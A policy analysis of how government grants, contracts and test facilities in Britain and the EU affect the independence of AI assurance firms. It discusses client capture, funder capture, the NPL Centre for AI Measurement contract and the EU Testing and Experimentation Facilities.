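# Public money and the independence of AI assurance firms

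## What AI assurance is and what makes an assurer independent

AI assurance is the work of measuring, testing or auditing an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and reporting whether people can trust it for a stated purpose. The customers are companies that build AI and organisations that buy it. The field is young, and *Going pro* (2025), a study by the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute, describes it as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Governments have begun to put public money into it through grants, test facilities, contracts and rules that create customers. Whether that money produces assurers who can report unfavourable findings depends on the details of each arrangement.

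### A hospital buys a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that reads chest X-rays and flags likely cancers. The vendor's brochure gives a high accuracy figure, but it is based on scans from other hospitals, with newer machines and younger patients. So the hospital hires an outside firm to assess whether the model is suitable for deciding which scans a radiologist reads first. The steps in this example follow a procedure that Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried out on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency.

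The wording of that request sets the standard. A model that is good enough to reorder a queue may be nowhere near good enough to send a patient home unseen. The list of audit questions in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) opens on the same point: is the system fit for purpose in its intended, likely or actual setting? (NTIA is the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department.)

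The assurer then needs access to the system. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the assurer may need to know the limits of the system's intended use and to see its training data, outputs, algorithm, parameters, monitoring and update records, and documents on who manages all this. Assurers often struggle to get this material because vendors worry about trade secrets and some don't have the records in usable form.

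Once it has access, the assurer runs the model on, say, two thousand of the hospital's old scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis. It counts the cancers the model misses by patient age, sex and scanner. It also asks the vendor's engineer what happens when the model changes, and the radiologist what she does when she disagrees with the model. Kim and colleagues wrote separate questions for each of these roles and a rubric for scoring every stage of a system's life against good practice.

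The report might conclude that the model can order the queue of scans from the fixed machines but misses too many cancers on scans from the two portable ones, and that the hospital should repeat the test after each update. Retesting is easy to neglect, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and argues that findings should lapse once their assumptions fail. The hospital can use the report to decide whether to buy the model, negotiate with the vendor or decline the purchase. The vendor, however, would prefer that other hospitals not see the findings about the portable machines.

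### Tests, audits and certificates

Running the old scans through the model is testing. In an audit, someone compares the test results and other evidence with a set of criteria and reports where the system falls short. Certification is a certification body's formal statement that a product, process or management system meets a standard. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines certifiers and laboratories and decides whether they are competent and impartial. In Britain, that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

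Buyers can easily mistake one for another. If the X-ray vendor holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, the certificate covers the vendor's management procedures, not how many cancers the model misses in this hospital. The upper level is also incomplete. The UK government reported that, in September 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against that standard, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

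Kim and colleagues treat audits as the mostly retrospective and punitive part of assurance. In the rest, by their account, assurers examine how developers built the system and help them improve it while they work. This is probably more useful to the vendor than an audit, but an assurer who has spent months helping to improve a model ends up judging its own advice.

A vendor's check on its own model is a first-party check, and a check by the hospital, as the user, is second-party. A third-party assurer neither built the system nor uses it. Kim and colleagues ask only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would allow an assessor from another team in the same company. First-party checks have the advantage that insiders can see everything, and in 2024 NTIA judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent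 ones. It also thought that companies may go easier on themselves than an outsider would. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), included focus groups with 35 members of the public. They felt that assurance would not be trustworthy if it came only from a developer with a profit motive.

### Who pays, who chooses, who controls access, who may publish

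Being a third party is a weak test of independence. The firm in the hospital story is a third party whether the hospital or the vendor hired it, but few people would read its report the same way in both cases. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) separates outside auditors whom the developer selects or pays from public bodies, publicly appointed auditors, academics and civil society groups. To judge how independent an assurer is, one can ask who pays it, who chooses it, who controls its access to the system, and who may publish what it finds.

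The answers can come apart. A regulator could send the vendor the bill and still pick the assurer itself, so that the vendor cannot shop around for a lenient one. An assurer with a generous and disinterested funder may find that the vendor will show it only a brochure. And if the assurer cannot publish, its discovery about portable machines protects one hospital and no others. In the X-ray case the answers might look like this:

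| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor hires the assurer | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Hospital hires the assurer | Hospital | Hospital | Vendor | Hospital, within the vendor's confidentiality terms |
| Ministry funds the assurer's test methods, vendor hires it | Ministry and vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Ministry pays for the audit and assigns an assurer | Ministry | Ministry | Vendor, unless a law compels it | Whoever the ministry's terms name |

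In the third row public money has changed half of one answer and left the rest with the vendor.

Even an assurer inside the state can lack control over its access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) but has no legal power to make companies share them. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), news broke in September 2026 that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access came back after 17 days, and a larger budget for the institute would not have restored it sooner.

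Private evaluators of frontier models work under similar limits. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

### Client capture and funder capture

Client capture occurs when an assurer softens its findings because it depends on the company it inspects for income or access. It can happen without a bribe. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, described the mechanism in a comment included in NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), saying that companies may be reluctant to hire auditors who do independent and rigorous work when others offer something more superficial. After a few rounds of such choices, the lenient firms have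 the contracts, even if every auditor is honest. Stein and colleagues, drawing on earlier audit research, write that private auditors fail to produce high-quality audits when they share conflicts of interest with the companies they audit.

Funder capture is the same weakness, except that the assurer softens its findings or avoids certain subjects because it depends on a government or another funder rather than a client. Suppose the firm in the hospital story tires of pressure from vendors, stops working for them and lives on a grant from the health ministry. This frees it from client capture. Eight weeks before the grant is due for renewal, the ministry announces that it will put the X-ray model in every hospital in the country. The finding about portable machines is now as awkward for the ministry as it was for the vendor.

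The firm could tone the finding down or spend the year on another product. The second is harder to detect because it leaves no report for an outsider to compare with the evidence, as they could with a softened one. The firm may suffer both kinds of capture at once if the ministry pays for its methods and vendors pay for its audits.

### The size of the British market

Any public money for "the industry" reaches a mixed group of firms. In 2024 DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and producing £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce, minus what they spend on inputs). Of these, 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms and 33 were in-house adopters. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance, accounting for about £360 million of the gross value added. The count excludes non-profits and academic institutes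 because they do not sell commercial services.

So 524 is a poor estimate of the number of independent checkers. Developers and in-house adopters make up 49% of that total. Some of them may check other companies' systems, but many could be selling tools or checking their own systems. The UK government wrote in the 2025 roadmap that third-party firms are a relatively small portion of the market.

The same roadmap mentions 161 "UK-based assurance firms" and attributes that number to the 2024 study. It does not define the group, and no combination of the study's four categories adds up to 161. Perhaps 524 firms sell in Britain and 161 of them are based there, but that is a guess.

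The forecasts need even more caution. In 2024 DSIT forecast that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many barriers still in place. Ten months later the roadmap raised the figure to over £18.8 billion, provided that Britain deals with the barriers to widespread AI adoption, but did not explain how it was calculated. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the market would have to grow by about 18% a year for eleven years to meet the first forecast and about 30% a year to meet the second. A ministerial statement from the day the roadmap was published, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), gives the figure as "as much as" £18.8 billion rather than "over", so the same number was presented as both a maximum and a minimum. It is best read as an estimate of how much AI assurance Britain would buy if it adopted AI widely.

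### The case for public money

Frontier Economics did the economic analysis for DSIT. Its paper *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* argues that the market is below its potential and names four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and coordination failure.

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a sale knows much more than the other. The hospital cannot easily tell a careful assurer from a sloppy one, so it has little reason to pay the careful one's higher price. Evidence on quality is worrying. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics that could cause harm.

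A positive externality is a benefit to people who did not pay for it. If one firm works out how to test X-ray models on portable machines and publishes the method, every hospital gains and the firm cannot charge them. Economists call such a method a public good, and private companies tend to produce too few of them. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, is an example. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that with sustained government support it would significantly lower costs for new firms. It seems to benefit new and established firms alike in a way that no single client would have paid for.

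Uncertainty and coordination failure mostly cause delays. Investors wait to see which rules will apply, and firms hesitate to build for a standard until others have adopted it.

Demand is also weak. DSIT estimated the gap between the market's turnover and what buyers might spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the figure is. It found that many buyers do not understand the risks of AI or what assurance could do about them. *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), a guest article for the technology trade association techUK, still described both supply and demand as limited.

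Supporters of public funding have proposed several remedies. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, co-published a briefing requesting £10 million in seed funding and £50 million in prizes and milestone payments. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested subsidies to help companies take up certification schemes, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. The British government has since announced an £11 million innovation fund.

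In March 2024 NTIA, a US government agency, made an early official case for more federal support for independent AI auditing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It pointed to possible deficiencies in the supply, resources and independence of AI evaluators. The support could include help with access to systems, money for education and research, prizes, datasets, computing power and hiring into government. None of these is a fee for auditing a particular system, so auditors would still need someone to hire them. NTIA also wanted the government to build its own capacity to evaluate AI, as a backstop in case independent auditors did not provide adequate assurance.

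### The case against

One objection is that the state also promotes AI. In the foreword to the 2025 roadmap, the minister hoped that a strong assurance market would increase confidence in AI, drive growth and make Britain the most attractive home for businesses wanting to adopt it. *What is AI assurance*, an explainer from BCS, the British professional body for computing, notes that the government presents assurance as both a safety measure and a market development strategy. BCS is itself the government's partner in a consortium that aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026).

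The government would answer that the two aims support each other, since buyers who can trust a check will adopt AI sooner. That is true as long as the checks are favourable. When an assurer concludes that hospitals should not use a model yet, the aims conflict. The £18.8 billion forecast itself depends on widespread adoption.

Another objection is that grants make firms dependent on the funder. A small firm that wins a two-year grant uses it to hire staff and rent computing power, and by the second year it may need a renewal to survive. Stein and colleagues recommend paying external auditors from a mix of public budgets and industry fees, and advise auditors to be open about their clients and funding. Mixed funding makes it less likely that one dissatisfied payer can close the firm, but it also gives the firm a second payer to satisfy.

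Subsidised firms still need clients, and this objection looks the hardest to answer with a bigger grant. DSIT found that most users of assurance currently seek it to reduce risks to their reputation. A company with that motive wants a clean report and may be unwilling to pay for a tougher test. The Social Market Foundation briefing paired its seed funding with a three-year plan for introducing mandatory assurance standards, which would require companies to buy assurance. Without such a rule or a public buyer, a firm that uses a grant to develop an excellent test for X-ray models has to sell it to the vendors whose models might fail.

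## British grants and market-building

The British government's most direct answer to the shortage of money for AI assurance is the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. It announced the fund in the September 2025 roadmap, with a first round due to open for applications in spring 2026. The money would pay for new ways to find and deal with the risks of highly capable AI systems. According to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, the fund would focus on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy.

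Before spring, DSIT, the ministry in charge, signed a contract worth 95% of the fund's value with a government-owned laboratory. A small assurance firm could reasonably have started drafting a bid by then.

### The contract for a Centre for AI Measurement

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is Britain's national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. Under the contract, published as DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), it receives £10.5 million before VAT to run a new centre from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2030. The contract has four tasks:

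- set up a centre of excellence that speeds up the creation of testing and evaluation tools for AI systems
- carry out research on good practice, evaluation and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems
- support industry in developing, validating and verifying new assurance products and services
- coordinate the sharing of knowledge among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners.

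This was a direct award, a public contract that goes to one supplier without competition. DSIT published its intention to make the award at 10:39 on 7 January 2026 and the award at 11:10. A standstill of eight working days followed, in which a rival could have objected, and DSIT signed the contract on 21 January. DSIT's procurement record lists no earlier notice. A firm that wasn't watching the procurement site that week would have learnt of the centre only after the signing.

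DSIT held no competition, citing the "absence of competition for technical reasons and the lack of reasonable alternatives". It did not explain the technical reasons in the notice. They are fairly easy to guess for the research tasks, since Britain has one national metrology institute and its job is to make measurements that other laboratories can reproduce. The argument is weaker for helping companies develop products, because DSIT had run a competition for similar work two years earlier. The Alan Turing Institute, a national institute for data science and AI, also has a research theme on AI assurance. It might not have been able to run the centre, but nobody outside the ministry saw the comparison between the two institutes.

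The notice also gives the performance indicators, on which NPL reports every 12 months:

- at least three research outputs a year
- at least three collaborative research projects or industry engagement events in total
- at least three events or external engagements a year
- three or more training or outreach events for schools, small firms or communities (the notice reads "must exceed 3 or more", so the minimum could be four).

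All of these indicators measure activity. Twelve research outputs over four years would be a poor return on £10.5 million, so presumably everyone involved expects more, and the full contract may set other deliverables. But the published indicators do not measure whether a test method gives consistent results, whether any assurance firm has used it for a paying client, or whether it has caught a fault that a vendor missed.

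These indicators also don't reflect what the research finds. If NPL discovered that a popular way of testing chest X-ray models was worthless, that would count as one research output, the same as a paper recommending the method. The number of outside laboratories that had reproduced a result with the centre's methods, for example, would be a much better measure of whether the funding was effective.

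### Who owns the laboratory

When the government announced the centre on 29 January, NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said that it would become an "independent national resource". It has no obvious reason to please AI developers, but its position towards the government is different. Under a framework document that NPL (2025) agreed with DSIT, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology is NPL's only shareholder and appoints its chair. Ministers approve its corporate and business plans. DSIT also approves the choice of chief executive and places one of its own senior employees on the board.

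Another team in DSIT buys measurement work from NPL and is its main customer in the ministry. So in January 2026 DSIT owned NPL, bought its work and judged whether anyone else could do the job.

This doesn't mean that officials pressure the scientists. The board controls day-to-day operations, and NPL earns part of its income from competitively won work. Most measurement research also gives ministers little reason to worry. Funder capture becomes a real risk when the laboratory's findings concern something the state wants to use. NPL already does such work, supporting police use of facial recognition by testing how the systems' performance varies between demographic groups.

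That work makes NPL itself an assurer, and it could one day bid against the firms that its centre has a contract to help. The contract notice records that DSIT prepared a conflicts assessment but gives none of its contents.

On 22 July 2026, less than four months into the contract, the government announced that it was breaking up DSIT, NPL's owner. According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, while an enlarged business department took on science and innovation. The fact sheet does not mention NPL. The business department is probably its new owner, since one of the department's deputy directors, who is responsible for policy on AI adoption and the growth of the AI sector, was due to give the government's speech at the centre's official launch.

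In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT an example of government short-termism. A signed four-year contract probably protects the centre better from this sort of upheaval than a grant that needed renewal every spring.

### No open round so far

The AI Assurance Innovation Fund appears to have held no open round for firms by the end of September 2026. In March, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a House of Lords question about support for start-ups in AI safety and assurance (Parallel Parliament, *New Businesses*, 2026). She pointed to the new centre, up to £500 million for a government unit that backs British AI companies, and a scheme for trying out AI products under supervision, but did not mention a competition for assurance firms. In July, an OECD analyst's entry, *UK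 AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still described the £11 million as yet to be issued. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the agenda for a meeting on 28 September, included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

It isn't clear how much money such a round would have. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract, excluding VAT, comes out of the fund, £500,000 is left. With VAT, the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the entire fund, so the government may be accounting for it differently.

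NPL might also pass on some of its contract money. The programme for NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, on 10 November, offered information about "future funding and support opportunities". If that means grants, NPL, a state-owned laboratory that does testing itself, would be choosing which testing firms to subsidise.

Neither the government nor NPL appears to have published what the centre has spent. If the contract paid out evenly over its 48 months, the total would reach about £1.75 million by the end of November 2026, though actual spending is often lower in a start-up period.

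The visible work up to that point was mostly preparation. In September NPL opened a call for evidence, which closed on 9 October. It asked assurance firms, developers, buyers, researchers and regulators about gaps in what they can test and where public support would add value. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that the answers will help determine which testing problems the centre tackles first. Consulting first was sensible, but it meant the centre was still choosing its problems five months into a contract meant to bring tools to market faster. It does not appear to have released a finished tool since.

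Another source of public money for assurance firms is the UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which lists trust, integrity and assurance among its focus areas. It pays for equipment, infrastructure and the creation of an asset, but not for ongoing operating costs or routine commercial work afterwards. The ministry therefore has little funding it could threaten to withhold at renewal, which helps firms stay independent of it. But a firm that builds a test rig with such a grant still needs clients to pay the people who run it.

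The fund is also small next to the government's other AI spending. Computer Weekly reported a £200 million package in June 2026 to help businesses adopt AI, and in October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, about eleven times the size of the fund. There is little sign yet that private assurers have received money from the fund, which is the main reason it does not appear to have made them dependent on a ministry.

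### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

An earlier and much smaller scheme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, did pay outside teams to find new ways of auditing AI systems for bias. DSIT ran it with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. The Open University (2024), one of the winners, reported that the organisers chose four projects from 75 submissions. According to UKAuthority, expert assessors picked by DSIT and Innovate UK made the selection, and each project could receive up to £130,000. Funding totalled just over £500,000, and the scheme ended in March 2025.

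Applicants had to work on real uses of AI. They also had to consider how people and institutions produce bias, as well as how it shows up in the statistics. This was partly because purely technical approaches to fairness risk violating UK equalities law, according to a summary by fundsforNGOs (2025).

The UK government has published findings on all four projects. King's College London worked on early warning systems that predict cardiac arrest on hospital wards. Its approach built on an existing model called CogStack Foresight and was "neuro-symbolic", meaning it combined a neural network with explicit rules. The Alan Turing Institute made a toolkit for small companies and developers to check the fairness of language models used in finance. The Open University set out to give universities a framework for developing fairer learning analytics, which is software that analyses data about students.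 Coefficient Systems, the only company among the four, worked on finding bias in software that screens CVs.

In its roadmap, the government described the results of the grants as publicly available but gave no figures on uptake, and there seems to be no published evidence that a hospital, bank or employer has adopted any of them. A single adoption would be a modest return on half a million pounds, though research prototypes often go unused. Bias tests also have to be updated as models change, and the grants ended in March 2025.

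The Challenge's method of choosing whom to pay compares well with that of the NPL contract. Anyone eligible could apply, outside experts judged the bids, and each winner had to tackle a specific problem. The sums were also too small to make a university afraid of its funder. But the scheme was a poor way to create independent assurers. Three of the four winners were universities or research institutes, and the finance toolkit is for self-assessment, so its adoption by lenders would add first-party checks rather than independent ones.

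### Three routes to quality

Better tests don't help a buyer who cannot tell a careful assurer from a careless one. In the roadmap, the UK government considered three remedies. It could back a professional register or certificate for individual assurers, as other professions have, support certification of particular processes, such as a firm's bias audit, or rely on accreditation of whole firms.

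The government decided to start with individuals, mainly because it judged the market too immature for the alternatives. Standards for processes such as bias audits and performance tests exist, but many are new and few firms have adopted them. Assurers also tend to combine processes differently for each client. Certifying a process could fix a method in place while better ones emerge, and could give the impression that experts agree when they do not. The government was also worried about cost. It pointed to the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for cybersecurity products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the expense has put many firms off.

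Accrediting assurance firms posed a similar problem. The firms do such different things that a single set of requirements would be hard to write, and there are few standards to base it on.

There was already some demand for certifying individuals, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model from a related field. Research with the Turing Institute had also found that assurance firms train their own AI auditors because practical courses are scarce and expensive. Even so, the government thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body. It preferred to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required, and suggested AI auditing as the first specialism to certify.

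By postponing accreditation, which applies to the whole firm, the government delayed the remedy that deals most directly with client capture. A register of individual auditors can give an auditor a reason to resist a client, if softening a report could end her career. But when registration is voluntary, an auditor who loses it can keep working, and her employer decides which clients to keep and how much time she gets.

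In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certifiers of AI management systems had nearly finished its accreditation pilot and that twelve more were applying. For the pilot, it was watching certifiers carry out assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India. By late January 2026 UKAS had granted the first accreditation, to BSI, Britain's national standards body, according to the measurement and testing association BMTA.

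One form of accreditation arrived within five months of the roadmap. This doesn't quite refute the government's view of the market, because the accreditation covers only certificates for management procedures, and the seven certifiers are established general firms such as Intertek, LRQA and TUV UK. The pilot does not help, for example, a start-up with a good test for X-ray models.

### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

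In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, initially for one year, to build the profession. BCS leads it. The other founding organisations are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute, and the consortium also includes two independent experts, Dame Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. The trade association techUK leads a separate industry advisory group.

By the end of the first year, the consortium should produce a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a skills framework, and a statement of the information that assurers need from their clients. The work plan published by BCS also includes recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. One argument for doing this collectively comes from research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found, according to Computer Weekly, that using market incentives instead of formal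 regulation will require organisations to create shared definitions and practices.

Most members of the core group have a stake in the outcome. BCS called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the government chose that route, and it already sells professional membership. BSI sells certification, UKAS accredits certifiers, and NPL holds the £10.5 million contract. Of the independent experts, Hall is also NPL's strategic adviser on AI, and Smith runs a company that helps AI providers comply with EU law. None of this is improper, since Britain has a limited number of people who know the subject. But the Ada Lovelace Institute seems to be the only organisation in the group with no certificate, membership or test to sell.

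The role of techUK, the industry group, raises a different concern. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the association promised to make sure that the voice of companies "building, buying and deploying AI" is present throughout the process. Assurers will inspect some of these companies. Their influence matters a good deal for the statement on information access, which will shape what an assurer can expect to see, though it may not matter much for a skills framework.

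Suppose a draft of national guidance says that assurers should receive an X-ray model's error rates for each type of scanner. Vendors object that this is commercially sensitive, and the final version asks for "summary performance information". When the next assurer asks for the figures for portable machines, the model's vendor can cite the guidance and refuse.

The government would reply that outsiders don't know enough to write the list alone. In the roadmap it noted that third-party firms often lack insight into how developers build AI systems, and that new assurance methods need developers' input. This is a good argument, because outsiders might demand files that no developer keeps and overlook the logs that would reveal a fault. Companies can also ignore voluntary guidance that they find unworkable. techUK represents makers of assurance tools and buyers as well as developers, and its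 group only advises.

But developers can explain what records exist without deciding the minimum they must hand over. The consortium could separate these roles by publishing its drafts and the comments on them, so that anyone could see who had asked to remove the scanner figures.

In September 2026 techUK described the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way, and none appears to be finished. The information guidelines will be voluntary for companies, and the government has said only that it will explore ways of putting them into practice.

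## European test facilities paid for partly by the state

The European Union and its member states help fund farms, hospitals, factories and cities where companies can try out AI products before selling them. These Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) form four networks: agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for healthcare, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, and CitCom.ai for cities. According to the European Commission, each network has a budget of €40 million to €60 million, and the total is over €220 million. That is much more than Britain's assurance fund, most of which went to one national laboratory.

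Half of this funding comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for putting digital technology into use. The European Commission lists other EU funds, national and regional budgets, and the facilities' own resources as sources for the other half.

### Who runs the networks

Each network is a consortium of sites called nodes. Charité's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, a guide to the health network based largely on the Commission's answers to applicants, describes the original plan, under which each node would receive about €5 million from the EU over the life of the project and the same amount from its own country. Nodes could spend the money on robots, software and staff time but not on buildings, because the Commission wanted to upgrade existing sites.

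Applicants had to secure matching funds before they applied. The Commission ranked the proposals with the help of independent experts and funded one consortium per sector. This was more open than the direct award to NPL, but it favoured laboratories whose governments were willing to provide the matching funds. The European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025) names the Netherlands, Denmark and Austria as countries with organised schemes for matching Digital Europe grants, while many others have none. A good laboratory in a country without a scheme had to persuade a ministry case by case, find a private backer or use its own money.

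Research institutions lead all the networks. According to *Europe launches massive AI test facilities*, a 2023 launch statement from the Italian foundation FBK, the Technical University of Denmark leads the network for cities, FBK leads farming, the Berlin university hospital Charité leads health and the French research institute CEA-List leads manufacturing. The health network has 51 of the 128 partners, including metrology institutes and notified bodies, which are certification bodies that EU countries designate to check certain products before sale.

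So most of this money builds testing capacity inside established institutions. It may even make business harder for young assurance firms, which have to charge for work that a facility does for free. There seems to be no published evidence of this happening, and start-ups would not have run tests that need an experimental farm anyway. But the facilities also review companies' documents, which a start-up could do.

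### One company's test

Median Technologies, a French company with about 250 employees, makes AI that helps doctors diagnose cancer from medical images. It wanted to check the quality of its systems and strengthen its processes before the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposed tougher requirements. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025) presents what followed as a success story.

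Median went to LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory and a partner in TEF-Health. LNE assessed how the company develops and evaluates its AI. It read the design documents, the risk analysis and the evaluation plan, and identified parts of the process that lacked information. The Commission says this helped Median progress towards certification.

The Commission does not describe LNE running Median's models on any scans. The service sounds more like a practice audit than a test. Such a review can usefully find a gap in an evaluation plan, but it would not reveal that a model misses cancers on images from portable machines unless the gap concerned scanners.

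The Commission gives no price for the work. Under the original rules, small and medium-sized companies pay nothing while the grant lasts, and larger ones pay according to each node's price list. TEF-Health now offers smaller companies free or heavily discounted services, depending on the call. Any discount counts as state aid. If LNE's list price for such a review were €20,000 and Median paid nothing, Median would receive a certificate recording €20,000 of aid. The EU usually defines a medium-sized company as having fewer than 250 employees, so Median might have had to pay the full price if it had hired a few more people.

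The company signs a contract directly with the institution that does the work. The company keeps control of any data it supplies and owns the intellectual property it creates during testing, so applicants "can trust that results stay with them", according to Charité. The company is also expected to pay for its own travel.

The result is not binding. According to the guide, the facilities should not be seen as a replacement for certification bodies, so Median still has to satisfy a certifier, who can disagree with LNE. If LNE had found a serious fault, Median could have fixed it or ignored it. The facility appears to have no general duty to tell hospitals or a regulator.

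Results can reach a regulator through a regulatory sandbox, where a company develops or tests a product under an authority's supervision for a limited time. The facilities can supply equipment and expertise for the sandbox. The authority then writes an exit report, which the company may use as evidence that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024). But joining is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can stay out.

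Public money changes who pays for the test, but the company still chooses the tester, decides what the tester sees and largely controls who reads the findings.

### A safety filter that stops nothing

At the launch in June 2023, the organisers described the facilities as "a sort of safety filter" between new technologies and European citizens. They compared the facilities to Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars, and promised "testing and approval as a service". In the same statement, the coordinator of the manufacturing network said the aim was to speed up the uptake of AI products in the market, and the organisers compared doing both to pressing the throttle and the brake at the same time.

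The Commission currently describes the facilities almost entirely in terms of promoting AI. Their stated purpose is to help developers bring trustworthy AI to market more efficiently and to encourage its use.

The facilities cannot act as a filter because they have no power to hold products back. The comparison with crash tests fails for a related reason. Euro NCAP publishes star ratings for named cars, so a buyer can reject one with two stars, but a hospital choosing an AI model for X-rays has no list of the products that did badly at TEF-Health.

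There is a decent argument for keeping results private at this stage. The facilities take products that have worked in a laboratory but still need trials in real conditions, when faults are cheapest to fix. A robot maker may let an engineer who is there to help see the machine fall over, but would probably be more guarded in front of a regulator. Some European products are likely to be safer because of these sessions. The facilities are a good place to find faults, but a buyer should not treat a completed session as proof that the product is sound.

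The official measures of success also favour adoption. In its reply to the EU's auditors, the European Commission (2024) listed three indicators that concern AI: investment in the test facilities, use of them, and the resulting uptake of AI. The target for uptake is 100 cases by 2030 in which an organisation decides to build AI into its products, processes or services. If a node shows that a feeding robot injures calves and the maker abandons it, the node can count one user but no uptake, though stopping the robot may have been the most valuable thing the node did all year.

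### What the facilities have done so far

By the end of 2024, the four networks had supported 311 users, including 53 small and medium-sized companies. The EU and its partners had put in €189.7 million, above their 2027 target of €180 million. That is about €610,000 per user, but this is an unfair measure because the facilities had been fully open for only about a year and equipment lasts longer than that.

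It is more surprising that smaller companies, which can test for free, made up only 17% of users. The Commission does not break down the other 258 users. The facilities may have a healthy business if these were mostly large companies paying list prices, but the outlook after the grants end is worse if most were universities and public bodies.

The facilities' fee income would settle this question. They must declare it in their project budgets, so the Commission should have the figures, but no total appears to be public.

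There is also little evidence on whether the tests did any good. The Commission's evaluation reports no systematic data on benefits to users and no data yet on uptake. It drew on a large outside study, Technopolis Group's *Interim Evaluation of Digital Europe Programme* (2026), which included more than 100 interviews and five surveys. In the survey results, about 61% of users agreed that the services were more affordable than the alternatives, which is to be expected where a service is free, and 54% agreed that they were unique in the EU. But these answers pool the test facilities with supercomputers, training courses and local advice centres, so the results for the facilities alone could be quite different.

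The European Court of Auditors (2024), which checks how the EU spends its money, found that EU-funded AI infrastructure for smaller companies met important needs but was running late. It added that the different schemes had yet to show how they worked together. In a statement on the findings, it called infrastructure such as the testing facilities "slow to get off the ground". The Commission answered that the facilities were fully operational as of March 2024 and that their benefits would take time to appear. This reply is fair, because the auditors were judging the facilities in roughly their first months of full operation.

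The Commission also accepted a recommendation to give smaller companies a single access point to all this infrastructure by mid-2026. It rejected new AI-specific performance targets across the EU budget, arguing that they would burden grant recipients without clear benefits. But a year and a half later, its own evaluators complained that grant recipients had no formal obligation to track data on end users. TEF-Health already asks the tester and the client to fill in an evaluation form after each service, so publishing a summary of the answers, including how often a test uncovered a serious fault, would take little extra work.

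The Council of the European Union (2024), which represents the member states, welcomed the grants for the facilities and invited the auditors to follow up on their report.

### When the grants end

The launch statement called the facilities "permanent", but their grants are temporary. Every applicant had to present a business plan for operating after the EU funding ended, and the free services last only as long as the funded project. After that, a facility may make a profit, which the Commission would like it to reinvest.

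The EU earlier spent €319 million on open innovation test beds, where companies can test new materials. These were also meant to earn fees. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that fee income was below target as the grants ran out, and that a Commission report recommended that member states fill the gap.

This is the closest precedent for the AI facilities, though not an exact one. Testing a new coating differs from testing a cancer detector, and the AI Act may bring the AI facilities more customers as companies prepare for its requirements. However, those customers must also pay for the certification the law requires, and they could easily cut voluntary testing beforehand.

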